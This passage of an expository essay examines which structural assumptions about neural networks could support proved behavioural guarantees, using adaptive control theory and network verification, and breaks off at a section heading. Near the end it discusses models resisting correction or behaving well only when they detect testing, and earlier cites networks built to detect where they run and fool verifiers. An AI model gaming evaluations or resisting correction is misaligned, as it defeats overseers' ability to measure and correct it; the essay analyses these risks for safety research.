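# Which structural assumptions about learned models could support behavioural guarantees

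## Structure, parameters and what a guarantee says

A behavioural guarantee for a neural network is a proved statement about what the network will or will not do on every input in a stated set. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training by repeated correction on data. The people who run the training usually cannot predict how the finished network will treat an input it was not trained on. A proof would be useful where mistakes have serious consequences.

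A structural assumption is a claim that a system belongs to a stated class, without specifying the numerical parameters that distinguish one member from another. Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, has long used such assumptions as premises in proofs. Control theorists have proved that a designer can stabilise certain systems without learning their parameters, provided the systems belong to the assumed class. The question for AI safety is which facts about learned models, if any, could support the same kind of proof.

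### The general form

Write f_θ for a model whose parameters are the list of numbers θ. Let C be a class of parameter settings and P a property of behaviour. The guarantees at issue all have one form:

for every θ in C, P holds of f_θ.

P normally contains its own "for every". Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, states it as the requirement that, for all θ in a set W of allowed weights and all inputs x in a set A, the output lies in a set B of acceptable outputs. To use such a theorem, someone must prove mathematically that membership of the class implies the property, and also show that the model in hand belongs to the class. The second step can take anything from a line of arithmetic to a research programme.

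A very small model shows the form at work. Let the model be a linear score: multiply each input number by its weight and add up the results, s(x) = w·x. Assume only that the weight vector w has length at most 1, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Now shift the input by some δ of length 0.1. The score changes by w·δ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps that at the product of the two lengths:

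|s(x + δ) − s(x)| = |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 × 0.1 = 0.1.

The argument does not use the individual weights. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and δ = (0.06, 0.08), the score moves by exactly 0.1, so no smaller cap would hold for the whole class. With w = (0.3, 0.4), the same shift moves the score by 0.05, so the guarantee is true but loose. If a lender approves applicants who score above zero, an applicant at 0.3 stays approved after any change to the input shorter than 0.3, which is called the certified radius.

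Suppose the score has a thousand inputs, w has length exactly 1, and a tester tries shifts of length 0.1 in random directions. A typical shift changes the score by about 0.003, because a random direction in a thousand dimensions is nearly at right angles to w. A million trials would almost certainly find no change above 0.02. Yet a shift along w changes the score by the full 0.1, and anyone who can read the weights can find it immediately. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about deep networks: harmful perturbations are easy to compute but rarely arise by chance. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) notes that a test verifies one input, not the set of admissible ones. Unlike a proof, however, a test needs no structural assumption and can run on the deployed system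 itself.

### Imposed, verified and inferred structure

An engineer can impose structure through a network's design. Brau and colleagues survey networks made from layers that cannot magnify a change in their input. The largest factor by which a function can magnify such a change is its Lipschitz constant, so each of these layers has a constant of at most 1. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so the whole network cannot magnify a change either. This holds for any weights that training produces within the design.

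A network may also have structure that nobody built into it, but finding out whether it does requires a computation after training. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest between tools that perform such checks. One of its benchmarks contains networks that estimate how many records a database query will return, and one property the tools check is that a larger input always gets a larger estimate. A successful check yields verified structure, but only for that set of weights, so the check must be repeated if the network is retrained.

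Inferred structure rests on experiments. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, where a person might add and carry, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. "This network adds by that method" is a structural claim and potentially a very informative one, but it is supported by scientific evidence, not proof. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, lists among the field's main difficulties distinguishing explanations that match the model's computation from stories that people have imposed on it. The advantage of inferred structure is that it may apply to models whose designers never had proof in mind.

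### Opposite kinds of ignorance

Control engineers and machine-learning engineers lack different things. In their history of adaptive control (control that adjusts its own settings while it runs), Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, write the plant, meaning the system under control, as

dx/dt = f(x, θ, u, t),

where x is the state of the plant, u the control input and t the time. The field takes f as known and θ as unknown. Aircraft autopilots supplied the early motive: mechanics gives the form of the equations, while the coefficients shift with the flying conditions. According to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), the structure of the controller does not in general depend on the plant's parameter values, although its correct tuning does.

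A machine-learning engineer can read the exact value of every weight in a trained network. But Sharkey and colleagues observe that developers only need to design the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The engineer does know the network's architecture, which includes the number and width of its layers and how they are connected. The architecture defines a class of possible networks, but this class is usually far too wide to support a guarantee. With the right weights, a large enough network of a standard type can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, so hardly any property worth proving holds for every network in the class. The engineer lacks a smaller class that contains the trained network and implies something about its behaviour.

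*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a guarantee depends on such knowledge. Its table of methods that combine learning with control lists what the designer must know beforehand and what guarantee can follow for each family. If the designer knows that the dynamics are linear and learns only the coefficients, the method can guarantee robust stability. If the designer learns the dynamics with a neural network, a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant can guarantee stability. For model-free reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error without knowledge of the dynamics, the table lists the guarantee as "none intrinsic".

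### Why known weights are not enough

An engineer who has all the weights could, in principle, do without a broader class by letting C contain only the trained network and having a computer check P directly. This is called complete verification. Given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample, but the amount of computation required is an obstacle.

Most results concern ReLU networks, whose units pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one by zero, max(0, x). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that deciding whether some input makes such a network violate a linear property is NP-complete. Problems of that kind have solutions that are easy to check, but no known method finds them in reasonable time in every case, and none exists unless P = NP. Their argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. Write true as 1 and false as 0.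 A clause of the form "q₁ or q₂ or q₃" becomes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. Add up the outputs for all n clauses and ask whether the total can reach n. It can exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause at once, so a fast method for all network questions would also be a fast method for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem.

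Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the original proof, among them its treatment of inputs that lie between 0 and 1. They repaired the gaps, confirmed the result, and showed that the problem is already NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Narrowness does not rescue the verifier either: *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks only four units wide. (Strictly, it is the search for a violation that is NP-complete. Showing that no violation exists is the mirror-image problem, co-NP-complete.)

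The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, each of which is either on or off. With 300 units, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, roughly 10⁹⁰. As *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes, the question would reduce to linear programming if every unit simply passed its value on, and computers solve linear programs efficiently. Katz and colleagues worked on 45 networks of this size, built for ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient to show that no faulty behaviour exists. Their program avoided checking most of the on/off cases separately and proved several properties. One property capped the score for the "clear of conflict" advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The program proved it for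 41 networks after about 110 hours of computing in total, and ran out of time on the other four.

Verifiers have improved a great deal since. The 2026 competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, with properties covering changes to anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. It also included vision transformers, which their proposers had cut down to two or three layers to make them tractable. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. Faster tools often give up completeness. They compute outer limits on what the network can output, and return "unknown" when those limits are too loose to settle the question.

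Structural assumptions can make the search unnecessary. In the linear example, checking membership of C means adding up the squared weights, and if the check passes, the cap holds for every input. Wurm similarly says that designing a network to be monotone, so that its output never falls when chosen inputs rise, replaces a co-NP-complete check with a "syntactic invariant", a rule about how the network is written down.

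Reasoning about a whole class of models can, however, be harder than reasoning about a single one. Wurm also studied the question when each weight can vary within a small interval, as might happen when hardware faults corrupt the stored values. Unknown weights then multiply unknown signals, so the constraints become polynomial instead of linear. Deciding safety for ReLU networks becomes complete for ∀ℝ, a complexity class of problems about real polynomials that is at least as hard as co-NP. Shrinking the intervals does not make the problem easier. A class of models therefore helps only if it is chosen to allow a short argument from membership to the property, as with ‖w‖ ≤ 1.

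### The network as controller and the network as plant

Two quite different projects use the vocabulary of control. In one, the network is all or part of the controller, and the system it controls (the plant) is physical. Examples are ACAS Xu and a competition benchmark in which a network steers a quadrotor drone. In the drone benchmark, the tools must certify stability with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease proves that the drone settles. Much of the useful structure in such work comes from mechanics and does not depend on what the network has learned.

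In the other project, the network is the system being controlled. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) takes this view of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems. The post argues for repeated measurement and correction during RSI instead of plans that depend on specifying a system's values perfectly at the start. In this setting, mechanics does not provide f. A stability theorem for a drone with a neural controller is therefore weak evidence that a similar result could be proved for a language model, because the known dynamics that made the theorem possible may be missing.

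### Three tests for a proposal

A structural assumption can support a safety claim only if it holds for the deployed system, a capable model can satisfy it, and the guaranteed property rules out the harm.

Even when a structure is imposed by design, the assumptions made about it may be false. Annaswamy and Fradkov call it an idealization to suppose that only the parameters are uncertain, since real plants also have disturbances and unmodelled dynamics. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) describe a similar problem in software. Verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but deployed networks round, so the order of operations can change the result. In double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. They built networks that use such differences to detect where they are running and then change their behaviour, and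 every verifier the researchers tried was vulnerable.

A structural assumption has to allow the behaviour that people want from the model. A network that gives the same answer to every input satisfies any limit on sensitivity, but it is useless. Brau and colleagues note that feed-forward networks built from standard layers all have a finite Lipschitz constant, except those with attention layers, which are central to today's language models.

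A proposal can pass on both counts and still guarantee the wrong property. A certificate like the one Brau and colleagues describe establishes that a prediction is stable, so a model that is confidently wrong about an input stays confidently wrong about all nearby inputs. Katz and colleagues proved that some of the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead in situations they specified, but left to later work whether following the advice avoids collisions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guarantee relative to a specification of what counts as safe and a model of the world in which the system acts. Both are feasible for aircraft, but it is far from clear which set B of word sequences would represent "does not mislead the reader" for a language model.

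## The control-theory case: structure can be enough without parameters

The simplest stability proof in adaptive control concerns a plant with one state variable x and one input u:

x' = ax + u.

The prime means rate of change over time, and a is a constant that the designer does not know. If a is positive and the input is zero, x grows exponentially. The designer wants to bring x to zero from any starting value.

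Feedback of the form u = −kx gives x' = (a − k)x, so x shrinks whenever the gain k is larger than a. No fixed gain works for the whole class, because whatever number the designer picks, some plants have a larger a. The way round this is to let the gain rise for as long as x differs from zero:

u = −kx,  k' = x².

### A proof that holds for every a

Take the Lyapunov function

V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/2.

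Its rate of change is

V' = x·x' + (k − a − 1)·k' = (a − k)x² + (k − a − 1)x² = −x².

The unknown a cancels. V itself contains a, but V is used only in the proof and the controller never computes it. Since V cannot increase, x and k stay bounded. V also cannot fall below zero, so the integral of x² over all time is finite. Because x' is bounded, x cannot keep making ever briefer excursions away from zero, so it tends to zero. In the notation of the previous section, C contains every real number a, and P is the statement that x tends to zero.

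*Funnel control* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2023) proves a slightly more general version in which an unknown constant b multiplies the input. The designer needs to know that b is positive but not how large it is.

The path of the system has a simple shape. Since the rate of change of x² is 2(a − k)x², which equals 2(a − k)k', integrating from k(0) = 0 gives

x² + (k − a)² = x(0)² + a².

This is a circle in the plane of k and x. With a = 3 and x(0) = 1, its radius is √10. The state climbs from 1 to a peak of √10, about 3.16, when k passes 3, after a little under 0.6 units of time. It then falls to zero while k settles at 3 + √10, about 6.16.

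Any gain above 3 would have stabilised this plant, so the controller ends well past what it needed. From x(0) = 10 the same plant would end with a gain of about 13.4. The final gain therefore depends on the starting point as well as on a, and at no stage does the controller identify a. (Someone with a noise-free recording could work a out afterwards, but the controller has no use for the answer.)

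If the sign of the input is reversed, so that the plant is x' = ax − u, and the controller is unchanged, the closed loop becomes x' = (a + k)x. The same V then gives V' = (2k − 1)x², which is positive once k exceeds 1/2. A failed Lyapunov function does not prove that a system is unstable, but here the trajectory shows that it is. It follows the curve x² = x(0)² + 2ak + k² instead of the circle, and x and k each make the other grow faster. With a = 3 and x(0) = 1, both reach infinity at t ≈ 0.62.

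Knowing the sign of the input's effect is therefore enough to build a controller that succeeds, whereas a designer who knows a to ten decimal places but has the sign wrong will produce one that makes the plant worse.

A persistent disturbance can also stop the gain from converging. Berger and colleagues give an example with a = 0 and a disturbance that approaches 3. The state still tends to zero, as (1 + t)^(−1/3), but the gain is 3((1 + t)^(1/3) − 1), which grows without bound and is useless in practice. They fix this by not raising the gain while |x| is below a chosen tolerance λ. The gain then converges for every bounded disturbance, and the designer does not need to know the bound, but x approaches the band between −λ and λ rather than zero.

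### Four classical assumptions

For larger linear plants, the theory used to rest on four assumptions, which Mårtensson (1985), in *Adaptive Stabilization of General, Multivariable, Continuous- or Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, lists as "classical":

1. The designer knows the plant's order, which is the number of variables that describe its state. A cart on a track has order 2, for its position and its speed.
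2. The plant is minimum phase. If a controller holds the output at exactly zero, any motion that remains inside the plant dies away. In a plant without this property, a perfectly steady output can conceal an internal state that is growing.
3. The designer knows the relative degree, the number of poles minus the number of zeros. It equals the number of times one has to differentiate the output before the input shows up. For a force on a cart, the relative degree is 1 if the output is speed and 2 if it is position.
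4. The designer knows the sign of the high-frequency gain, meaning the direction in which the output first responds when the input rises.

The scalar plant meets all four assumptions, since it has order 1, no hidden motion, relative degree 1 and a positive sign. Relative degree matters because raising the gain does not always stabilise a plant. If the cart's position is the only measurement and the force is −k times the position, the cart oscillates forever for any positive k. Three identical first-order lags in a row (relative degree 3, transfer function 1/(s + 1)³) are stable without feedback but become unstable when the feedback gain exceeds 8.

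According to Logemann and Townley's *Adaptive control of infinite-dimensional systems without parameter estimation* (1997), a branch of adaptive control began in the early 1980s with the question of how far these four assumptions are necessary. The assumption that the sign is known seemed the hardest to give up. Helmke and Prätzel-Wolters (1987) recount that in 1983 A. S. Morse conjectured that no controller with a single adjustable variable could stabilise every scalar plant with an input of unknown sign. Roger Nussbaum soon found a counterexample.

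His idea fits in a few lines. Let the plant be x' = ax + bu, where b is not zero and may have either sign, and use

u = N(k)x,  k' = x²

for a function N still to be chosen. Integrating as before from k(0) = 0 and dividing by k gives

x²/k = x(0)²/k + 2a + 2b × (the average of N between 0 and k).

N must have an average that swings to larger and larger positive and negative values as k grows. N(k) = k² cos k works, since its average is close to k sin k for large k. If k grew without limit, the right-hand side would eventually turn negative, whichever sign b has. The left-hand side can never be negative, so k must stay below the value where that would happen. Because k is bounded, x goes to zero by the same reasoning as in the first proof. In effect, the controller pushes one way, then the other, harder each time, until a push in the right direction lasts long enough to bring x to zero.

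Not knowing the sign is a harder problem when there are several inputs and outputs, because the unknown is then an invertible matrix. The controller can cycle through a finite list of correction matrices that includes at least one suitable matrix for each plant. Logemann and Townley report that the list {1, −1} is enough for one channel, that a list of 6 is known for two channels and one of 32 for three, and that very little is known about the smallest possible lengths.

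### Searching through every controller

By 1985, as Mårtensson recounts, others had shown that the designer did not need to know the order of the plant or the sign of its gain. Morse had also built a controller for every minimum-phase plant with one input, one output and a relative degree of at most 2. Mårtensson replaced the two remaining assumptions with a weaker one, that the designer knows a whole number l such that some fixed linear controller with l internal variables would stabilise the plant. The designer need not know which controller that is, and the plant need not be minimum phase.

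The construction begins by attaching l integrators to the plant and treating them as part of it. A regulator with l internal variables then reduces to a matrix of constants that multiplies the measurements. For one input, one output and l = 1, the matrix has four entries, so each candidate regulator is a point in four-dimensional space.

Next, Mårtensson defines a path through this space that passes arbitrarily close to every point. Along the path, the direction of the matrix moves around a sphere without repeating and eventually comes near every point on it, much as a line with an irrational slope does on a torus. The length of the matrix sweeps across an ever wider range. A variable k sets the position on the path and grows at a rate equal to the squared size of the plant's inputs and outputs, so the search stops when those signals die out.

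It does stop, for two reasons. First, the stability of a linear system varies continuously with the regulator's constants, so any regulator that works is surrounded by a small region of others that also work. The path crosses that region infinitely often, each time for at least some minimum length. Second, the path is designed so that movement along it keeps slowing relative to the growth of k, so eventually the plant settles before the path leaves the region.

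Mårtensson cites a result by Byrnes, Helmke and Morse that, for continuous-time plants and adaptive regulators with a fixed structure, knowing such an l is necessary as well as sufficient. The necessity result does not apply to a variant Mårtensson also describes, which searches over l itself, because that variant's structure changes as it runs. *Adaptive Stabilization Without High-Gain* (1986) accordingly describes the prior knowledge needed for adaptive stabilisation as completely characterised. We rarely know so exactly which structural assumption a guarantee requires.

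Mårtensson called the regulator "absolutely useless for every practical purpose". It was valuable because it proved that such control is possible. Fu and Barmish (1986), in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, simulated a controller of this type on the scalar plant with a = 1 and the input reversed. The output started at 1 and peaked at 300,000 before it came down.

Nussbaum's method has a milder form of the same trouble. Brogliato (1992) calls its transient behaviour "quite violent", and Helmke and Prätzel-Wolters found that arbitrarily small sinusoidal noise at the input causes bursts when the gain follows k' = x². The guarantee also covers only the trajectory that actually occurred. Ilchmann and Logemann point out in *High-gain adaptive stabilization of multivariable linear systems* that a switching controller may settle on a gain that would not stabilise the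 plant from other starting points.

All of this assumes that the plant belongs to the class. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) examines what happens to standard adaptive schemes when it does not.

### Bounds and signs in place of a model

Two theorems from the 1960s need no adaptation and no equations for the plant. They are closer to what one could hope to say about a neural network, because they apply to nonlinear systems when only one property of the system is known.

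The small-gain theorem uses a bound. Measure the size of a signal by the square root of its total squared value over time, and let the gain of a system be the largest factor by which it can magnify that size. Connect two systems in a loop, so that the output of each, plus a disturbance, is the input of the other. Write e₁ and e₂ for the two inputs, d₁ and d₂ for the disturbances, and γ₁ and γ₂ for the gains. Then

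‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖d₁‖ + γ₂‖e₂‖  and  ‖e₂‖ ≤ ‖d₂‖ + γ₁‖e₁‖.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

(1 − γ₁γ₂)‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖d₁‖ + γ₂‖d₂‖.

If γ₁γ₂ is less than 1, finite disturbances can produce only finite signals in the loop. With gains of 2 and 0.4, the product is 0.8, so a disturbance d₁ acting alone can grow by a factor of at most 5. If the product is 1 or more, the inequality gives no bound, and the loop may or may not be stable.

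Small-gain proofs in control theory already use facts about learned models. A network that outputs zero for a zero input has a gain no larger than its Lipschitz constant, and Schoellig and colleagues list small-gain design among the methods that suit neural-network dynamics models.

The passivity theorem uses a sign property. A system with input u and output y is passive if it has a stored energy S, never negative, that satisfies S' ≤ uy. In other words, it cannot give out more energy than it has received and stored. A damper is passive whatever its exact friction law, provided the force always opposes the motion. Connect two passive systems in negative feedback, so that u₁ = −y₂ and u₂ = y₁. Then

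S₁' + S₂' ≤ −y₂y₁ + y₁y₂ = 0,

and the total stored energy cannot grow. If the first system also loses energy at a rate of at least εy₁² for some positive ε, the integral of y₁² is finite. Both systems can have enormous gains and the argument still goes through.

The adaptive proof at the start of this section is an instance of it. With κ = k − a − 1, the plant is x' = −x − κx, which loses energy through the −x term, and the adaptation rule κ' = x² is a passive system with input x and output κx. The two halves of V are the stored energies of the plant and the rule, and the terms in κ cancel in V' just as y₁y₂ does above. Reversing the input's sign breaks the proof because the two terms then add.

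### Stability is weaker than safety

None of the adaptive results so far limits how far the state can move from zero before it settles there. In the scalar example with positive a, the peak is √(x(0)² + a²). If the state starts at 1, the peak is 3.16 for a = 3 and about 100 for a = 100. For any fixed limit, the state of some plant in the class will exceed it before settling.

Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy (2026) point out in *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* that stability and accurate tracking do not ensure safety, particularly while the controller is still adapting. By safety they mean that a state that starts inside a permitted set never leaves it.

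It is tempting to conclude that safety always needs bounds on the parameters, but that is slightly too strong. A method called funnel control keeps the error inside a region that the designer chooses in advance. The knowledge it relies on is purely structural, and *Asymptotic tracking by funnel control with internal models* (2023) lists it as the relative degree, stable internal dynamics and the sign of the gain. A simple version for the scalar plant, with a wall at distance r, is

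u = −x / (1 − x²/r²).

The gain goes to infinity as x nears the wall, so for any value of a, the gain exceeds a before x reaches the wall. With r = 2, a = 3 and x(0) = 1, x rises to about 1.63 and stays there. With a = 100, it rises to about 1.99.

However, to hold the plant still, the controller must apply an input of size a|x|, which is about 4.9 in the first case and 199 in the second. Berger and colleagues note that the standard theory of funnel control assumes unconstrained inputs, and real actuators have limits. Suppose the input can never exceed 10 in size. A plant that starts at x = 1 with a greater than 10 then diverges under any controller, because ax is already larger than any input the controller can apply. With limited inputs, no controller keeps the whole class safe, so the designer needs an upper bound on a.

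Given such a bound A, the fixed gain A + 1 solves the scalar problem without adaptation, shrinking x from the first moment for every a up to A. Fu and Barmish obtained a comparable result for larger plants. They assumed that the order has a known limit and that the set of possible plants is compact, which implies a bound on the parameters. A finite list of regulators then covers every possible plant. Their controller works down the list, switches a finite number of times, and keeps the state below a fixed multiple of its starting size. The same multiple holds for every plant in the set, so an arbitrarily small start can no longer lead to peaks like the one at 300,000.

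Recent work on safe adaptive control makes the same kind of assumption at the outset. Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025), in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, study plants of the form

x' = Ax + B(u − F(x)θ),

where A, B and F are known and the parameters θ are not. Their first assumption puts θ inside a known, bounded, convex set. An adaptive controller makes the plant follow a reference model, and a second mechanism holds the reference model back from the edge of the safe set by a buffer. The size of the buffer depends on the distance from the current estimate of θ to the farthest parameter in the set. If the set were unbounded, that distance would be infinite and the method would have no usable buffer. With a bounded set, the buffer shrinks to nothing as the tracking error does, so caution early on does not cost performance for ever.

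Engineers can usually get such bounds. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (Kamaldar, 2026) also assumes one, and lists physical laws, manufacturers' datasheets and experiments on the system as possible sources. Manufacturers publish a drone's maximum payload, for example, but nobody publishes a comparable figure for how strongly a language model's behaviour can respond to a training step.

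Loose bounds also make controllers more conservative. Kamaldar observes that controllers built for the worst case brake earlier and move more slowly, and that if the bounds are wide enough, there may be no input they can certify as safe. Adaptation is meant to recover the lost performance by learning, but learning can itself be unsafe.

Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, gives an example with a device that is either healthy or worn. Each command u earns a reward of u. In a worn device it also uses up θu² of a fixed thermal margin d₀, and the only evidence of wear is a noisy reading of θu. Larger commands give clearer evidence of wear but use up the margin faster. Before its commands would exceed a worn device's margin, the controller can gather at most θd₀/(2σ²) units of evidence, where σ is the noise level, however long it waits. To exceed that margin with an error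 probability of 1/T² over T rounds, it needs about 2 log T units. With θ = 1, d₀ = 2, σ = 1 and T = 1,000, 1 unit is available and roughly 14 are required. Saligrama proves that every controller that is safe for both devices must then lose a fixed fraction of the reward a healthy device could have produced, over any horizon. This loss is unavoidable even though the designer knows the structure and both possible parameter values.

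### Control theory applied to AI alignment

Two proposals from 2025 apply this theory to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to the field because much current work consists of observations about particular models and is hard to generalise. Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware to society, and proposes specifying what can be measured and what can be adjusted at each layer.

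The worked example joins two of the layers. Perrier treats the model's weights w as the state of a plant and each training update u as the control input:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise.

A safety score, such as a toxicity rating, is the output:

y(t) = c·w(t) + noise.

Both noise terms are Gaussian, and the designer knows the vector c. Under these assumptions, finding the best controller is a textbook calculation. A Kalman filter estimates the weights from the scores, and a linear rule computes the update.

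The first equation mostly restates how training works, since a training step does subtract something from the weights. Nearly all the substantive assumptions are in the second, which requires behaviour to be a known linear function of the weights. A network with two layers of ReLU units and no constant terms violates this, because doubling all the weights quadruples the output, whereas a linear function would double it. A linear approximation may hold for small changes around a given model, but using it in a guarantee would require a bound on the error. One of Perrier's cost functions also penalises distance from a set of target weights, which assumes that somebody has already found suitable target weights.

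Perrier calls the example a toy model and addresses the objection that large models are too complex and nonlinear for this treatment. Perrier replies that stochastic and robust control are designed to handle uncertainty, and that approximate models can still yield useful safety bounds. This is true, but robust control gets its guarantees from a stated set of possible plants, as in the examples above, and the reply does not include one for a language model. Perrier lists faithful models of how AI agents behave over time as future work.

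Beren Millidge, whose 2025 post on recursive self-improvement appeared in the previous section, asks for much less. He proposes that developers test a model after each round of self-improvement and push it back towards the target through further training, edits to the model or steering of its internal activity, much as engineers correct a spacecraft's course on the way to Mars. He argues that they would not need a detailed theory of how self-improvement changes a model, because simple controllers often manage complicated systems, and a system held near its target behaves almost linearly.

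Millidge does require each control to push in a reliable direction, so turning up a dial marked "go left" must move the system left by some amount. This is the fourth classical assumption, the sign of the gain, and the reversed scalar plant shows what happens without it. It is a far weaker requirement than Perrier's known vector c, and developers can test it. But it doesn't hold automatically. Perrier's survey of alignment problems includes the finding that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned much more broadly, so an intervention can have the right sign for one behaviour and the wrong sign for another. Like the engineer with many channels, a developer who cares about many behaviours needs more than a single sign.

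Nussbaum's method offers little comfort here, since it finds the right sign by pushing hard in the wrong direction first.

Millidge also assumes that the model starts out reasonably well aligned, that it does not strongly resist correction, and that developers can pause it between rounds, which removes the delays that often destabilise feedback. The second condition has no counterpart among the four classical assumptions, because an aircraft does not change its behaviour when someone reads its instruments. If a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, a feedback loop can drive the measured y to its target while the behaviour that developers want to control drifts. Developers can read every weight, but Millidge expects that observing a model fully will take significant advances in interpretability.

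## The case for bounding sensitivity: Lipschitz networks

An engineer can bound a network's sensitivity from its weights alone, without understanding what the network has learned. The bound plays the same role as the gain in the small-gain theorem, where one number replaces a full description of a system. If the designer builds the bound into the network, a guarantee for a new input takes no more computation than running the network on that input once. According to Brau and colleagues, no currently known method provides such a guarantee with less computation.

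### From a margin to a certified radius

Most of this work concerns image classifiers. The network F receives an image x as a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and returns one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. For ordinary Euclidean distance, the Lipschitz constant of F is the smallest L such that

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. Let y be the predicted class, and let the margin M(x) be the gap between its score and the runner-up's. Then no change δ with

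‖δ‖ < M(x) / (√2 L)

can alter the prediction.

The proof, which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, give in full, takes only a few lines. Choose any rival class j. Adding δ changes F_y by some amount a and F_j by some amount b. The list of scores as a whole moves by at most L‖δ‖, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². Since (a − b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a + b)², which is at most 2(a² + b²), the gap between the two scores changes by

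|a − b| ≤ √2 L ‖δ‖ < M(x).

The gap was at least M(x) to start with, so y still beats j, and the same holds for every other rival.

Suppose L = 1 and the top scores are 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3. The margin is 0.7, and the certified radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. With L = 10, the radius would be only 0.049. An upper bound on L is enough for the proof, but a looser bound gives a smaller radius. The factor of √2 cannot be made smaller in general. If F returns its two inputs as two scores, then L = 1, and a step of length d that lowers the larger input and raises the other by the same amount reduces the margin by √2 d.

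These radii are visually small. A common choice for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, is 36/255. That covers a change of 36 brightness levels (out of 255) to a single colour value, or of about 0.65 of a level to all 3,072 values.

Brau and colleagues compare a standard ResNet-56 with a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, using the same CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The theorem therefore implies that its Lipschitz constant is at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or roughly 100. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. The ResNet's margin is about thirty times larger, but an attacker can change its prediction with a perturbation less than a third as long as the one the 1-Lipschitz network provably withstands.

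The usual measure of success over a test set is certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated value. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that this is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under the best available attacks is an upper limit. Better attacks can lower the upper limit but cannot invalidate a certificate, at least in exact arithmetic. Checking whether an input is certified takes milliseconds, according to Murray (2026) in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*.

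### Layer by layer

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a trained network is NP-hard, so engineers usually use an upper bound, the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer Wx + b, the constant is the largest singular value of W, which is the greatest length W can give a vector of length 1. A ReLU has a constant of 1.

The bound can be wildly pessimistic, because it assumes that every layer stretches in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, give a neat example on the interval from 0 to 1:

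Z(x) = 1/2 − max(0, x − 1/2) − max(0, 1/2 − x).

The graph of Z rises from 0 to 1/2 and falls again, with a slope never steeper than 1. But each of its two weight matrices has a largest singular value of √2, so the product of these values is 2. Applying Z twice gives the same function as applying it once, because Z leaves numbers between 0 and 1/2 unchanged. A network made of 20 copies therefore also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, while the product of its layers' largest singular values exceeds a million. The product is too large because it doesn't account for the fact that the two ReLUs in each layer are never on together. Shi and colleagues define a refined product that counts only combinations of units that can be on at the same time, and it gives exactly 1 here.

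Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the looseness on a small image classifier with ordinary training. The product bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, and the median certified radius was 0.012. When they trained the same architecture for a small bound and large margins, the ratio dropped to 1.42 and the median radius rose to 1.02. The median attack they found against the ordinary network had length 0.97, so more than half the test images were now guaranteed against changes larger than those that typically broke the original network. The gain came from changing the network, since a tighter bound on the original could have raised its radii only up to the distance at which attacks succeed.

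### Building the bound in

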